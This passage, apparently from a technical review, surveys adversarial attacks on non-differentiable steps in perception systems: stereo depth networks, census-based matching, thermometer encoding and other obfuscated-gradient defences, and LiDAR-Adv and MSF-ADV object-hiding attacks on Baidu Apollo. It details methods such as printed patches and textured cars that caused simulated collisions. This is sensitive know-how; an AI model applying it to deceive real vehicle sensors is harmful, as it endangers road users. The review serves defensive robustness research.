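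How well a filter resists an attacker depends largely on where it gets its information. A geometric check misses any obstacle that isn't on its list. The guard of Patiño Idarraga and colleagues gets its information about traffic lights from the driving network, so an altered camera image could mislead both. It also uses radar to detect solid objects on the planned path, and altering the camera image doesn't change the radar signal. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) notes that filters whose limits come from past data are also hard to prove safe in situations the data never covered.

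A filter that accepts or rejects paths would add another non-differentiable step, which a white-box attacker would also replace with a smooth one. The attacker would then search for an image that makes a dangerous path win and hides the danger from the filter. Such an image may exist if the filter relies on the cameras, but if it relies on radar or on LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, the attacker also has to deceive a second sensor.

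## Stereo depth estimation: a system that already uses the soft step

Most neural networks that estimate depth from a pair of cameras have a softmax built in, whereas in the attacks on driving planners it existed only in the attacker's copy. Like the planners, these networks score a list of candidate answers, but they return the softmax-weighted average of the candidates instead of the highest-scoring one. An attacker can therefore differentiate this step of the real system directly, without the mismatch that a softmax copy of an argmax introduces.

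### From two images to a distance

A stereo camera takes two pictures from positions slightly apart. Each object appears farther to the left in the right-hand picture than in the left-hand one. The size of this shift, called the disparity, gives the distance:

depth = f · b / d,

where f is the focal length in pixels, b is the distance between the cameras and d is the disparity in pixels. If f · b is 350, a disparity of 50 means 7 m and a disparity of 10 means 35 m. Errors matter more at long range. Lowering the disparity by three pixels moves the first point only to 7.4 m, but it moves the second to 50 m.

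For each pixel in the left image, the network must find the pixel in the same row of the right image that shows the same point. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (Liu, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into four stages. The network first computes features for every pixel of both images. It then compares these features at every possible disparity and assigns each disparity a cost, which is low for a good match. Next, it corrects the costs using those of neighbouring pixels. Finally, it turns each pixel's list of costs into one disparity.

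The obvious choice for the last stage is an argmin, which returns the position of the lowest cost. Kendall, Martirosyan and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-End Learning of Geometry and Context for Deep Stereo Regression*, replaced it because it returns only whole pixels and blocks the gradients needed for training. Their "soft argmin" applies a softmax to the negative costs and averages the disparities:

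d̂ = Σ_d d · softmax(−c)_d.

Most later networks followed this design.

### An average between two surfaces

Suppose a pixel lies on the edge of a car 7 m from the camera, and the wall behind the car is 35 m from the camera. The matching cost is 1.0 at a disparity of 50, 1.2 at a disparity of 10, and very high everywhere else. An argmin would return 50. The softmax gives the two candidates weights of 0.55 and 0.45, so the weighted average is 32, which puts the pixel 10.9 m away, in the empty space between the car and the wall.

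The planner's copy had the same problem with its two swerves, but here the deployed system itself gives the in-between answer. Kendall and colleagues warned of this and relied on training to produce a single peak for most pixels. The network can also learn to multiply its costs by a constant, which is equivalent to learning the sharpness β. A factor of 10 would raise the car's weight to 0.88 and bring the distance to 7.7 m. However, Chen, Chen and Cheng (2019) found in *On the Over-Smoothing Problem of CNN Based Disparity Estimation* that double peaks remain common at the edges of objects. They address this by averaging over only one peak when the network is in use.

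Averaging also makes some attacks easier. An attacker can change the result of a soft argmin by moving a little weight to a distant candidate, whereas changing the result of an argmin requires making a wrong disparity the best match. If a pixel on the wall has nearly all its weight at 10, moving 5% of the weight to 150 raises the average to 17, and the wall appears 21 m away instead of 35 m. Averaging over only one peak would prevent this, but choosing the peak is again a hard step, which an attacker could replace with the full average in a differentiable copy.

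### Early evidence from *Stereopagnosia*

In *Stereopagnosia*, Wong, Mundhra and Soatto (2020) attacked three networks on KITTI, a standard dataset of street scenes recorded from a car. They changed the left and right images independently, limiting the change to each pixel value to between 0.002 and 0.02, depending on the test (about 0.5 to 5 brightness steps out of 255). The table gives the share of pixels whose disparity was wrong by more than three pixels and more than 5%.

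| Network | No attack | One step, budget 0.002 | One step, budget 0.02 | 40 steps, budget 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | 3.3% | 38.1% | 97.3% | 100% |
| DeepPruner | 1.2% | 5.9% | 59.9% | 100% |
| AANet | 1.3% | 4.2% | 42.1% | about 87% |

Random noise within the same size limits had almost no effect. The attacks' success surprised Wong and colleagues, because stereo depth depends mostly on geometry. Where a surface has visible texture, two images are enough to determine its distance, and a network relies on training only to fill in plain areas such as sky. The smallest changes caused errors mostly in plain areas, but the 40-step attacks also changed the depth estimates for textured surfaces, where simple matching would have given the right answer.

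PSMNet, the weakest of the three, stacks the features of the two images for later layers to compare, while the other two networks compare features explicitly. This suggests that the weakness lies in how the networks match learned features. *Left-right Discrepancy for Adversarial Attack on Stereo Networks* (Wang, Hui and colleagues, 2024) gives further evidence. It adds a term to the attack's loss that rewards differences between the features of matching points. On CREStereo, a newer network, this more than tripled the average error on KITTI compared with attacking the output alone.

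### A network built on greater-than tests

*Towards Adversarially Robust and Domain Generalizable Stereo Matching* (Cheng, Healey and Wu, 2021) replaces learned features in the matching with the census transform, an older method that compares each pixel with its neighbours. A neighbour at least as bright as the centre gives a 1, and a darker one gives a 0. If the centre has brightness 64 and the neighbours have 124, 74, 32, 124, 18, 157, 116 and 84, the result is 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The mismatch between two pixels is the number of places in which their strings differ. *CBMV* (2018), a paper on combining matching methods, notes that the string stays the same under any change that preserves the order of brightness, such as a longer exposure.

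A learned network then corrects the costs, and a soft argmin produces the disparity. In one version, another learned network adds context from the left image.

The census transform limits what any attacker can do, with or without gradients. The attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, so the difference between two pixels can change by at most 2ε. For ε = 0.03, that is about 15 brightness steps. In the example, only the neighbour with brightness 74 is that close to the centre, so the attacker can reverse one test out of eight. On a plain wall, where all the pixels are similar, the attacker can reverse nearly every test.

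The tests also have zero derivatives, so without the context network, no gradient reaches the images. Cheng and colleagues warn that the system would then falsely appear "unattackable". To attack it fairly, they replaced each test a > b with the sigmoid function of C(a − b), where C = 100,000.

### Changing the same physical point in both images

Only an attacker with access to the camera feed can change the two images independently. A sticker on a wall looks much the same to both cameras. Cheng and colleagues built this constraint into PGD by searching for a single map of changes, P, and adding it to both images:

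right image: I_R(x, y) + P(x, y)

left image: I_L(x, y) + P(x − D(x, y), y),

where D is the true disparity. Each physical point therefore changes by the same amount in both views. The attack leaves points that only one camera can see unchanged, and the error rates exclude them. In principle the change could even help the network, since it puts the same mark on both halves of every correct match.

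The search ran for 20 rounds with a step size of 0.01, starting from zero perturbation. The table gives the share of KITTI pixels with an error above three pixels.

| Network | No attack | Same change in both, 0.03 | Same change in both, 0.06 | Independent changes, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | 0.16% | 54.8% | 83.7% | 89.9% |
| GANet | 0.10% | 29.9% | 68.7% | 79.1% |
| LEAStereo | 0.42% | 29.1% | 63.6% | 64.3% |
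| Census, no context | 0.32% | 2.5% | 8.1% | 16.3% |
| Census, with context | 0.27% | 3.8% | 6.2% | 11.3% |

These figures come from attacks that use the sigmoid relaxation. Without it, PGD would not change the images when attacking the version with no context, and the measured error would stay at 0.32%.

### More robust, or only harder to differentiate

The census network is vulnerable to the sigmoid attack. At a budget of 0.03, the attack raised the share of pixels with an error above one pixel from 4.1% to 24.6% without context. The network's advantage in robustness may be smaller than it appears in the table, because the choice of C gives reason to doubt that the attack was strong enough to test it.

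In *Revisiting Non-Parametric Matching Cost Volumes for Robust and Generalizable Stereo Matching*, a 2022 version of the work, Cheng, Wu and Healey explain why they used the sigmoid on both the forward and backward passes instead of only the backward pass. The derivative of a sigmoid with output p is proportional to p(1 − p), which is zero when p is exactly 0 or 1, as it always is for the real test. But backward-only substitution can avoid this problem by computing the derivative from the brightness difference instead of the hard output.

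A sigmoid with C = 100,000 has almost the same fault. Two pixels one brightness step apart differ by 0.004. Multiplying by C gives 392, and in 32-bit arithmetic the derivative there is zero. The derivative is nonzero only when two pixels differ by less than about a quarter of a step, which mostly means exact ties. At a tie the copy returns 0.5 and the real test returns 1, so the copy is least accurate where it has a gradient. Yet with a budget of 0.03, the attacker can reverse tests on pixels up to 15 steps apart. Setting C to about 50 would give a useful slope over that whole range. The search therefore got no gradient from most of the tests it could have reversed, and a better attack would probably do more damage.

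A comparison of matching methods in the 2022 paper supports the same conclusion. At a budget of 0.03, the error was 15.2% when the network matched learned features, 18.2% when it matched by absolute differences in brightness (SAD), and 3.8% with the census transform. Cheng and colleagues write that the census transform is "much more robust than SAD due to its non-differentiability". If that is the reason, much of the advantage could disappear under an attack with better gradients. The 2ε limit is a sounder explanation, but the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

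The result for absolute differences also shows that protecting the correct match isn't enough to stop the attack. The attack changes both images by the same amount, so it hardly alters the cost of the correct match, but the network still failed on 18.2% of pixels. The attacker can make wrong matches look better or exploit the learned layers that follow, and can do either against the census network too.

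Training on attacked images (adversarial training) narrowed the gap. Afterward, PSMNet's error at a budget of 0.03 was 1.40%, compared with 1.39% for the census network with context, although PSMNet's error on unaltered images rose to 0.66%. *A Survey on Deep Stereo Matching in the Twenties* (2024) nevertheless describes the census design as avoiding the vulnerabilities of feature matching. An attack that uses a much softer sigmoid in the backward pass, or one that needs no gradients, would test that claim better.

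### Striped patches and painted cars

Recent attacks use repeated patterns, which have long been a problem for stereo matching. If a pattern repeats every 20 pixels, a disparity that is wrong by 20 pixels matches as well as the correct one. The census transform does not prevent this, because identical regions produce identical strings.

Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, found that repetition alone had little effect on RAFT-Stereo, a newer network that repeatedly corrects its depth estimate. The network estimated that a patch of repeated texture was 7.1 m away when the true distance was 7 m. Adding gaps between the tiles in both directions raised the estimate to 14.1 m. They then used gradients to design the tile itself. The loss rewarded errors in the patch's estimated depth, and two further terms pushed the tile's pixels towards black or white and discouraged fine detail.

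In digital tests, Xing and colleagues placed a patch of about 0.9 by 1.3 m at 5 m from the camera. They counted a pixel as a failure only if its disparity fell close to zero, which made the patch seem very far away. This happened for 55% of pixels on PSMNet, 97% on DeepPruner and 92% on STTR, a transformer network. Printed patches still made a board look farther away than it was, but by less. Xing and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to changes in lighting and to taking the two pictures separately with one phone. The patches also disturbed the Intel RealSense D435i, a commercial depth camera, but the evidence is example images without error rates.

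Patches made by gradient search often fail on networks other than the one they were made for. Liu and colleagues made patches for nine networks and tried each on the other eight. When they attacked the final disparity, fewer than 10% of the patch's pixels were wrong in each of the 72 pairings. They then searched about 44,000 combinations of simple patterns using only the networks' outputs. These patterns caused errors on 62% to 90% of the patch's pixels on the network used for the search. In 60% of the pairings with other networks, they caused errors on more than half of the pixels. Most of the patterns had repeated blocks and many holes. Xing and colleagues report good transfer for their gradient-made patches, which also consist of repeated tiles, so the repetition probably matters more than the details of each pixel. Neither group tested the census network.

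Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, cover a whole car with a printed texture that makes its estimated depth blend into the background. Their copy includes a differentiable renderer, which draws the car as each of the two cameras would see it and lets gradients flow back to the texture. The attack depended on rendering the two views accurately. When they drew both views from the left camera's position, 67% of the car's pixels still stood out from the background in depth, compared with only 6% when they used the correct positions.

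In a driving simulator, Zhao and colleagues passed the results to the planning software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. The car behind hit the painted car in 62% to 76% of runs, depending on the stereo network. It never hit a car with ordinary paint, and it hit cars with earlier patches in at most 17% of runs. A texture made for PSMNet also worked on RAFT-Stereo, where 13% of the car's pixels stood out, compared with 79% for an ordinary car. In a physical test with a 1:30 scale model and two phones, 7% to 10% of the painted model's pixels stood out, compared with 40% to 56% for the unpainted one.

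## Images recoded into discrete levels: one step, two substitutes

The census network may look more robust than it is because the attackers used a poor relaxation. The same doubt arose in 2018 over thermometer encoding, a defence for image classifiers. A second group attacked the encoding's non-differentiable step with a different substitute, and the defence failed.

### A row of ones and zeros for each pixel value

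Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, proposed recoding every image before the network classifies it. Each pixel value x, between 0 and 1, becomes a row of l ones and zeros:

τ(x)_k = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise.

On ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. As the pixel brightens, the ones advance along the row like the liquid in a thermometer.

Recoding images into discrete levels responds to a theory that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values. If a network multiplies each value by 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results, an attacker who changes every value by 0.031 in the worst direction moves the sum by 0.95, though no single change would be noticeable. A code that jumps between levels was meant to make the network's response less linear.

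The code does stop some changes. With a budget of 0.031, the attacker can move a value of 0.66 only between 0.629 and 0.691, and the code is the same throughout that range. But a value of 0.62 is close enough to the threshold at 0.6 for the attacker to switch off the sixth element. With ten levels and evenly spread values, more than half of the values lie within 0.031 of a threshold. Each crossing also moves the code by a full level, or 0.1, about three times the budget. Many harmful changes may therefore remain, but the attacker can't use the code's derivative to find them because it is zero.

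### The defenders' attack: a softmax over the levels

Ordinary PGD gets no gradient through the code, so Buckman and colleagues designed an attack called logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA). It searches over scores, or logits, for the levels instead of over pixel values.

1. For each pixel value, find the levels within the budget, give each a random score, and exclude all the others.
2. Turn the scores into weights with a softmax, and average the codes of the levels using those weights.
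3. Run the network on the averaged codes, and move every score by a fixed step according to the sign of its derivative.
4. Lower the temperature, which raises the sharpness β, and repeat from step 2.
5. At the end, give each pixel value the level with the highest score.

A value of 0.62 can reach two levels, with the codes 1111100000 and 1111110000. If their scores are equal, the network receives the average of the two, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0, and no real image produces that 0.5. Early in the search, a large share of the values may have mixed codes like this, so the gradient measures the network's response to inputs that the deployed system never produces.

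The falling temperature is meant to remove the mixing gradually, but it may not go far enough. Rakin, He and colleagues (2018), in *Blind Pre-Processing*, a defence that builds on thermometer encoding, ran LS-PGA for seven rounds with a factor of 1.2 per round. Starting from 1, β then reaches only about 3 in the last round, which leaves a weight of 5% on the second of two levels whose scores differ by 1. (Their printed algorithm multiplies the temperature by 1.2, which would make the softmax softer each round. The factor belongs to the sharpness.)

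### The rival attack: a ramp on the way back

Athalye and colleagues ran the real encoding on the forward pass and replaced it only on the backward pass. Their substitute for each element of the code is a ramp:

τ̂(x)_k = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1).

The ramp is zero up to the threshold and then rises with a slope of 1. For a value of 0.66 on ten levels, it gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding these numbers up (taking the ceiling) recovers the code, 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues write that rounding them down (taking the floor) recovers it, but that gives ten zeros, so the printed formula needs a ceiling. The error doesn't affect the attack, which computes the real code directly and takes only the slope from the ramp.

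Judging by the same numbers, Athalye and colleagues probably needed the real encoding on the forward pass because the ramp would have given the network a faint version of the code it was trained on.

The ramp is crude even as a slope, because it passes back the gradient only of elements that are already 1. For a value of 0.62, the sum includes the sixth element, which the attacker can switch off, but also five others that stay on whatever the attacker does. For a value of 0.68, the attacker could switch on the seventh element, but the ramp gives that element a slope of zero. A value below 0.1 gets no gradient. A random start and many rounds can make up for some of this, because once a value crosses a threshold, the new element has a slope too.

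### What each attack found

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031.

| Model | LS-PGA | Ramp attack | Ordinary PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, ordinary training | 50% | 0% | no gradient |
| Thermometer encoding, adversarial training | 80% | 30% | no gradient |
| No encoding, adversarial training | – | – | 47% |

Buckman and colleagues had reported raising the best accuracy under attack from 50.00% to 79.16%. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% figure using LS-PGA, then reduced it to 30% with their own attack. Without adversarial training, half the budget was enough to reduce accuracy to 1%, no better than that of an undefended network.

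The two attacks differ in their number of rounds as well as in their substitutes. Buckman and colleagues trained with seven rounds of LS-PGA, while Athalye and colleagues ran their attacks for 100 to 10,000 rounds, as needed. Some of the gap may therefore come from the longer search rather than a better gradient. Running LS-PGA for as long, or using its softmax only on the backward pass, would separate the two effects.

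With adversarial training, the model with the encoding did worse than the model without it. Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [max over δ of L(x + δ; θ)],

where L is the loss and δ is a permitted change. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so the training uses the loss that an attack finds, which is only a lower bound. If the attack is weak, training can push this bound down while the true maximum stays high. The plain network trained against PGD with exact gradients. The thermometer network trained against LS-PGA, and its weights only had to cope with the changes that LS-PGA found. Training the thermometer network against the ramp attack would show whether the encoding adds anything once the training attack is a good one.

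The original evaluation already contained a warning about LS-PGA. Buckman and colleagues also tried a transfer attack, using images made on an ordinary adversarially trained model. These images reduced the thermometer model's accuracy to 67%, while LS-PGA, with full knowledge of the model, reduced it only to 80%. An attacker with full knowledge could have used the same images, so LS-PGA must have been missing harmful inputs. A transfer attack that outperforms a full-knowledge attack is one of the five signs of a bad gradient described earlier.

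Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, later attacked the adversarially trained model without using the encoding. They added noise to the test images, recorded the model's scores, and trained four ordinary networks to reproduce those scores. Attacks on these copies succeeded against the real model on all 100 images tried. But the attacks were allowed to change the images more. The changes had an average Euclidean length of 2.79, whereas changing all 3,072 values by 0.031 gives a length of only 1.72. The 100% success rate is therefore not comparable with the 30% accuracy in the table.

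### When rounding does protect

Thermometer encoding combines two things, rounding to levels and a new way of writing the levels down. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, studied the rounding alone. They ran the real rounding forward and, on the way back, used a softmax over the levels c_t:

g(x) = Σ_t c_t exp(−α|x − c_t|) / Σ_t exp(−α|x − c_t|).

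This is the usual softmax average, with closeness to the pixel value as the score and α as the sharpness. They describe it as more sophisticated than the identity function that Athalye and colleagues had used against rounding. The two are equivalent for PGD with signed steps. Each pixel value affects only one rounded value, and g always rises with x, so its derivative is positive and can't change the sign of the gradient. Any rising function gives the same steps unless its derivative rounds to zero. Thermometer encoding is different because each pixel value affects a whole row of elements. The substitute determines how much each element contributes to the pixel's gradient, and a different weighting can reverse the gradient's sign.

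Chen and colleagues obtained the following accuracies under attack. The digits come from MNIST, a set of handwritten numerals, and the photographs from CIFAR-10.

| Images and training | Budget | No rounding | With rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary | 0.3 | 0% | 75.4% (2 levels) |
| Digits, adversarial | 0.3 | 92.7% | 97.3% (2 levels) |
| Photographs, ordinary | 2/255 | 4.2% | 9.1% (8 levels) |
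| Photographs, adversarial | 8/255 | 45.5% | 46.8% (8 levels) |

Rounding helped with the digits because nearly all their pixels are either almost black or almost white. A budget of 0.3 is rarely enough to move such a pixel across the midpoint. In a typical digit, the attacker could change the rounded value of only about 47 of the 784 pixels. Photographs have pixels of every brightness, so many lie near a threshold wherever the defender puts it. Wider levels leave fewer pixels near a threshold but destroy detail. When Chen and colleagues retrained the ordinary network on photographs with two levels per colour, accuracy under attack with the small budget of 2/255 rose to 46.4%, but accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 95.0% to 80.4%. Choosing the levels to suit the data did not remove this tradeoff.

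To prove that some digits were safe from any attack within a given budget, Chen and colleagues listed every rounded image that an attacker could produce from each digit and checked that the network classified all of them correctly. At a budget of 0.1, they proved 96.4% of the 10,000 test digits safe. At 0.3, they proved only 4.3% safe, mostly because the lists became too long to check. The 75.4% and 97.3% in the table therefore still depend on the strength of the attack.

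### Nine defences from one conference

Thermometer encoding was one of nine defences that Athalye and colleagues re-examined, all from the same 2018 machine-learning conference. They chose defences said to withstand a white-box attacker and left out two with mathematical guarantees. Seven of the nine relied on unusable gradients. The table lists all seven, and its last column gives the accuracy that remained under attack. The defences were tested on different images and with different budgets, so the figures can't be used to rank them.

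| Defence | How the attack got past it | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Ramp on the way back | 0% |
| Compressing, cropping or reassembling images | Identity on the way back, EOT, or both | 0% |
| Randomly switching off neurons | EOT | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | EOT | 0% |
| Detecting unusual inputs by their distance from neighbours | High-confidence inputs made on the undefended classifier | 5% |
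| PixelDefend, which cleans images | Backward-only substitution | 9% |
| Defense-GAN, which cleans images | Backward-only substitution | 55% |

Athalye and colleagues count the first six as completely circumvented and Defense-GAN as partly circumvented. Four of the seven required backward-only substitution. Among the image transformations, cropping required only EOT, while JPEG compression and rounding to fewer colours required only the identity as the backward substitute. Two others required both methods because they are random and non-differentiable. One restores randomly dropped pixels, and the other rebuilds the image from patches of clean images.

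The detector's designers argued that it would be hard to evade, though they did not propose it as a complete defence. Images that the undefended classifier got wrong with high confidence passed it anyway, so attackers did not need a gradient through the defence.

The two defences that did not rely on unusable gradients both used adversarial training. The plain version, by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy. The other added attacked images from an earlier model to its training and kept 15% accuracy at half the perturbation budget. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce either defence's accuracy below the level it had claimed.

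### Hiding the step, or making it harder to copy

An early response, from Rakin and colleagues, was to hide the encoding. They accepted that the seven defences failed against a white-box attacker, and proposed assuming that the attacker knows everything except the preprocessing. A hardware circuit with a secret key smooths and rescales the image, then rounds it to 15 levels and applies the thermometer code. Under LS-PGA, this raised the accuracy of a digit classifier without adversarial training from 0% to 98.29%.

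That result is little evidence about the ramp attack, because LS-PGA had already proved weak and keeping a step secret rules out the white-box attacker. The secrecy may also fail, since Rakin and colleagues let the attacker see the training data before and after preprocessing, and an attacker could fit a differentiable copy to those pairs.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques*, still assumed a white-box attacker but tried to make the substitute fail. The identity substitute relies on g(x) ≈ x, where g is the preprocessing step, so they looked for steps that are non-differentiable and random, and that produce an image far from the original while keeping the classifier accurate.

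Their best design first applies a form of JPEG compression. It then divides the image into a grid, stretches or squeezes each part by a random amount, and drops some pixels. On a standard similarity scale, where identical images score 1, the result scores 0.31 against the original, compared with 0.77 for rounding to fewer colours. The classifier still labelled 95% of the unaltered test images correctly.

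Qiu and colleagues tested the defence on 100 photographs from ImageNet. The attacker had to produce a particular wrong label, with a root-mean-square change of at most 0.05. The identity combined with EOT succeeded on only 7% of the images and left accuracy at 58%. They then tried a "semi-brute-force" attack, which ignores the compression, uses EOT through the random distortion alone, and tests each candidate on the full defence until one works. It succeeded on 40% of the images after 50 rounds. After 10,000 rounds, which took almost 20 hours, it succeeded on 90% and left accuracy at 8%. In their abstract, they nevertheless claim a success rate below 7% for the strongest attacks.

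They call the longer attack impractical because it takes so many rounds, and they could increase that number by adding compression steps. The attack needed 59 rounds to reach 50% success against the basic design, 538 with a second compression step, and more than 10,000 with a third. Athalye and colleagues had already rejected this kind of argument because, in their view, merely making each attack take longer does not make a defence more robust.

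The reasoning behind the design is also too narrow, because a substitute only has to resemble the step it replaces, whatever that step does to the image. Qiu and colleagues treat g(x) ≈ x as the key assumption of backward-only substitution, and say that all earlier non-differentiable defences satisfied it. Thermometer encoding didn't, because it turns one number into a row of ten. The identity can't replace such a step, but the attack worked with a ramp. In Qiu and colleagues' own comparison, an attack with the identity also reduced accuracy to 10% against the compression step used alone, which they class as moving the image far from the original.

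A better substitute for the full design seems possible. If the distortion shifts part of an image by five pixels, using the identity as its derivative puts the gradient five pixels away from where it belongs. Qiu and colleagues' description suggests that the attack with 7% success treated the whole chain this way. But the distortion is differentiable, as the semi-brute-force attack shows, so the attacker could use its true derivative and keep the identity only for the compression. Running the complete defence forward and averaging the gradient over random distortions would then account for both steps. Qiu and colleagues leave an attack on both the compression and the distortion to future work.

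## LiDAR perception in Baidu Apollo: copying hand-written steps

Apollo, Baidu's driving system, reduces the detail in its laser measurements, much as thermometer encoding rounded its input, but only to save time and not to resist attacks. A LiDAR sensor can record millions of points per second, and software can handle them faster after sorting them into a grid and summarising each cell in a few numbers. In *Navigating Threats*, a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, Guesmi and Shafique (2024) write that industrial driving systems have widely adopted such grids.

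The summaries have no useful derivative when a point moves sideways. In *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) replaced them with smooth versions and used this copy to design solid objects that Apollo fails to detect. Their attack, LiDAR-Adv, works only against LiDAR. In 2021, a team with some of the same members extended it to MSF-ADV, which hides an object from a camera as well.

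### From laser points to obstacles

Each laser pulse that returns to the sensor gives a point with three coordinates and an intensity, the strength of the returned light. The sensor computes distance from the pulse's travel time. An object's colour hardly affects that time, so the attacker has to change the object's shape.

LiDAR-Adv targets version 2.0 of Apollo, which finds obstacles in five steps:

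1. It uses a detailed map to discard points outside the area of interest.
2. It sorts the remaining points into a grid of vertical columns, or cells, according to their two horizontal coordinates.
3. It describes each cell with eight numbers: the count of points, their maximum and mean height, the intensity of the highest point, the mean intensity, whether the cell is non-empty, and the cell's direction and distance from the sensor.
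4. A neural network takes this grid and predicts several values for each cell, including the probability that it belongs to an obstacle, a confidence score and the type of obstacle.
5. Hand-written code joins cells with an obstacle probability above 0.5 into clusters. It keeps a cluster only if the average confidence exceeds 0.1 and the cluster contains more than three points. It then draws a box around each one and tracks the boxes from frame to frame.

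The sorting in the second step blocks the gradient. In a single row of cells, each one unit wide and numbered by its centre, cell 2 runs from 1.5 to 2.5. If a point moves from 2.3 to 2.4, no count changes. If it moves to 2.6, cell 2 loses a point and cell 3 gains one. The height features respond when a point moves up or down, but they don't change when it moves sideways until it crosses a cell boundary.

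### Rendering the laser beams

The attacker's object is a mesh, a surface made of triangles, and the attacker can move only the triangles' corners (the vertices). The copy must therefore begin with a renderer, a function that computes where the laser points would fall on a given mesh.

Cao and colleagues took a real scan of a road and worked out the direction of each beam from the point it had hit. They then placed the mesh in the scene and computed where each beam first meets it. If the beam reaches the object before the background, the new point replaces the old one. With the sensor at the origin and a beam in direction r, the new point is t·r, where

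t = (n · v) / (n · r).

Here v is a corner of the triangle that the beam hits, and n is a vector perpendicular to the triangle. The distance t varies smoothly as the corners move, so it has a derivative. (The derivative leaves out beams that narrowly miss the object. If the object grew slightly, they would hit it and create new points, but the formula covers only beams that already hit.)

Changing an obstacle's shape can only move a LiDAR point along its beam. Most beams that reach an obstacle ahead are nearly horizontal, so the points move mainly horizontally, which doesn't change the real cell features.

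### Soft counts

To get a gradient through the counts, Cao and colleagues let each point count partly towards neighbouring cells. In the first version, the weights depend linearly on the distance to each cell's centre. The point at 2.3 is 0.3 from the centre of cell 2 and 0.7 from the centre of cell 3, so it adds 0.7 to the count for cell 2 and 0.3 to the count for cell 3. If it moves right by 0.1, it adds 0.6 and 0.4.

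In three dimensions a point lies among eight cell centres, and trilinear interpolation gives it a weight in each cell that is the product of three one-dimensional weights. Multiplying the weights increases the blur. For example, a point with weights of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 in its own cell adds only 0.504 to the count there, while the real system adds 1.

According to Cao and colleagues, these errors changed the network's predictions and made it difficult to transfer objects from the copy to the real features. They give no success rate for this version. Their remedy was to replace the linear distance with a steep S-shaped curve. In one dimension, the weight becomes 1 − d, with

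d = ½ + ½ tanh(μ(|u − c| − ½)),

where u is the position of the point, c is the centre of the cell and μ is 20. This is the sigmoid relaxation of the test "is the point within half a cell of the centre?", with a sharpness β of 2μ, or 40. (The formula in the 2019 paper subtracts 1 instead of ½ and has no absolute value. Taken literally, it gives the point at 2.3 almost full weight in both cells. The form above follows the paper on MSF-ADV.)

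The steeper curve removes nearly all of the error but also most of the gradient. Cao and colleagues therefore tried a blend, with a share α of an even steeper curve (5μ) and a share 1 − α of the linear weight. The table compares the versions for the point at 2.3, with α = 0.9 as an example.

| Version | Added to cell 2 | Added to cell 3 | Slope of cell 3's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real count | 1 | 0 | 0 |
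| Linear | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Tanh, μ = 20 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.013 |
| Blend, α = 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.1 |

At this point the blend has a larger error than the tanh version but more than seven times its slope. At the centre of a cell, the tanh slope is below one ten-millionth, while the linear part of the blend keeps a slope of 0.1 almost up to the centre.

The copy derives the other features from the soft counts. For the mean height, it divides each column into levels and averages them, weighted by their soft counts. The non-empty feature is the sign of the count, which is 1 for any positive number. Cao and colleagues handle this hard step with the straight-through estimator, but the soft counts replace the real ones on both the forward and backward passes. The tanh version therefore marks cell 3 as occupied although it is empty, because it adds 0.0003 to the cell's count and the sign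 turns this into a 1. The maximum height has the same problem because it also uses the sign.

### What the gradient leaves out

The copy ends at the network's output, so it doesn't include the clustering, the bounding boxes or the tracker. To hide an object, the attacker minimises the confidence scores of the cells the object covers, plus a penalty that keeps its surface smooth and close to the original shape.

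This works because the clustering code drops a cluster when its average confidence is 0.1 or less. Lower confidence can therefore only help the attacker, who doesn't need a derivative of the threshold. The tracker is harder to account for because it combines several frames. Cao and colleagues attacked single frames and used expectation over transformation (EOT) across positions and orientations to make an object that stays hidden as the car moves.

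The researchers measured success by checking whether Apollo's own perception software, with its hard counts and clustering, reported an obstacle. They also tried an evolutionary attack, which needs no gradient and instead makes 500 random variations of the shape in each round and keeps the best five. The table shows how often each attack hid a cube over 45 combinations of position and orientation.

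| Attack | 50 cm cube | 75 cm cube |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR-Adv | 32 of 45 (71%) | 23 of 45 (51%) |
| Evolutionary | 28 of 45 (62%) | 16 of 45 (36%) |

The differences are only four and seven cases, so they are weak evidence that the gradient helped. Cao and colleagues also point out that LiDAR-Adv's shapes are visibly smoother, which makes them easier to manufacture.

In a further test, a single object optimised for nine positions at once stayed hidden at all nine, both on the copy and in the deployed Apollo system. The attack could also change an object's label, for instance to pedestrian. It succeeded in 75% of cases across four starting shapes with four target labels each.

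Finally, Cao and colleagues 3D-printed an object at full size, put it on a road and drove a LiDAR-equipped car past it. Apollo's software detected the object in none of 36 frames. It did detect a plain box of the same size, but in only 12 of 18 frames.

### Adding the camera

Driving systems usually combine several sensors, partly in the hope that an attacker can't deceive all of them at once. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* with MSF-ADV, an attack on multi-sensor fusion (MSF). The attack changes only an object's shape, which affects both the laser points and the object's shading and outline in the camera image. It renders the camera image with a second differentiable renderer and uses the known positions of the two sensors to keep the views consistent.

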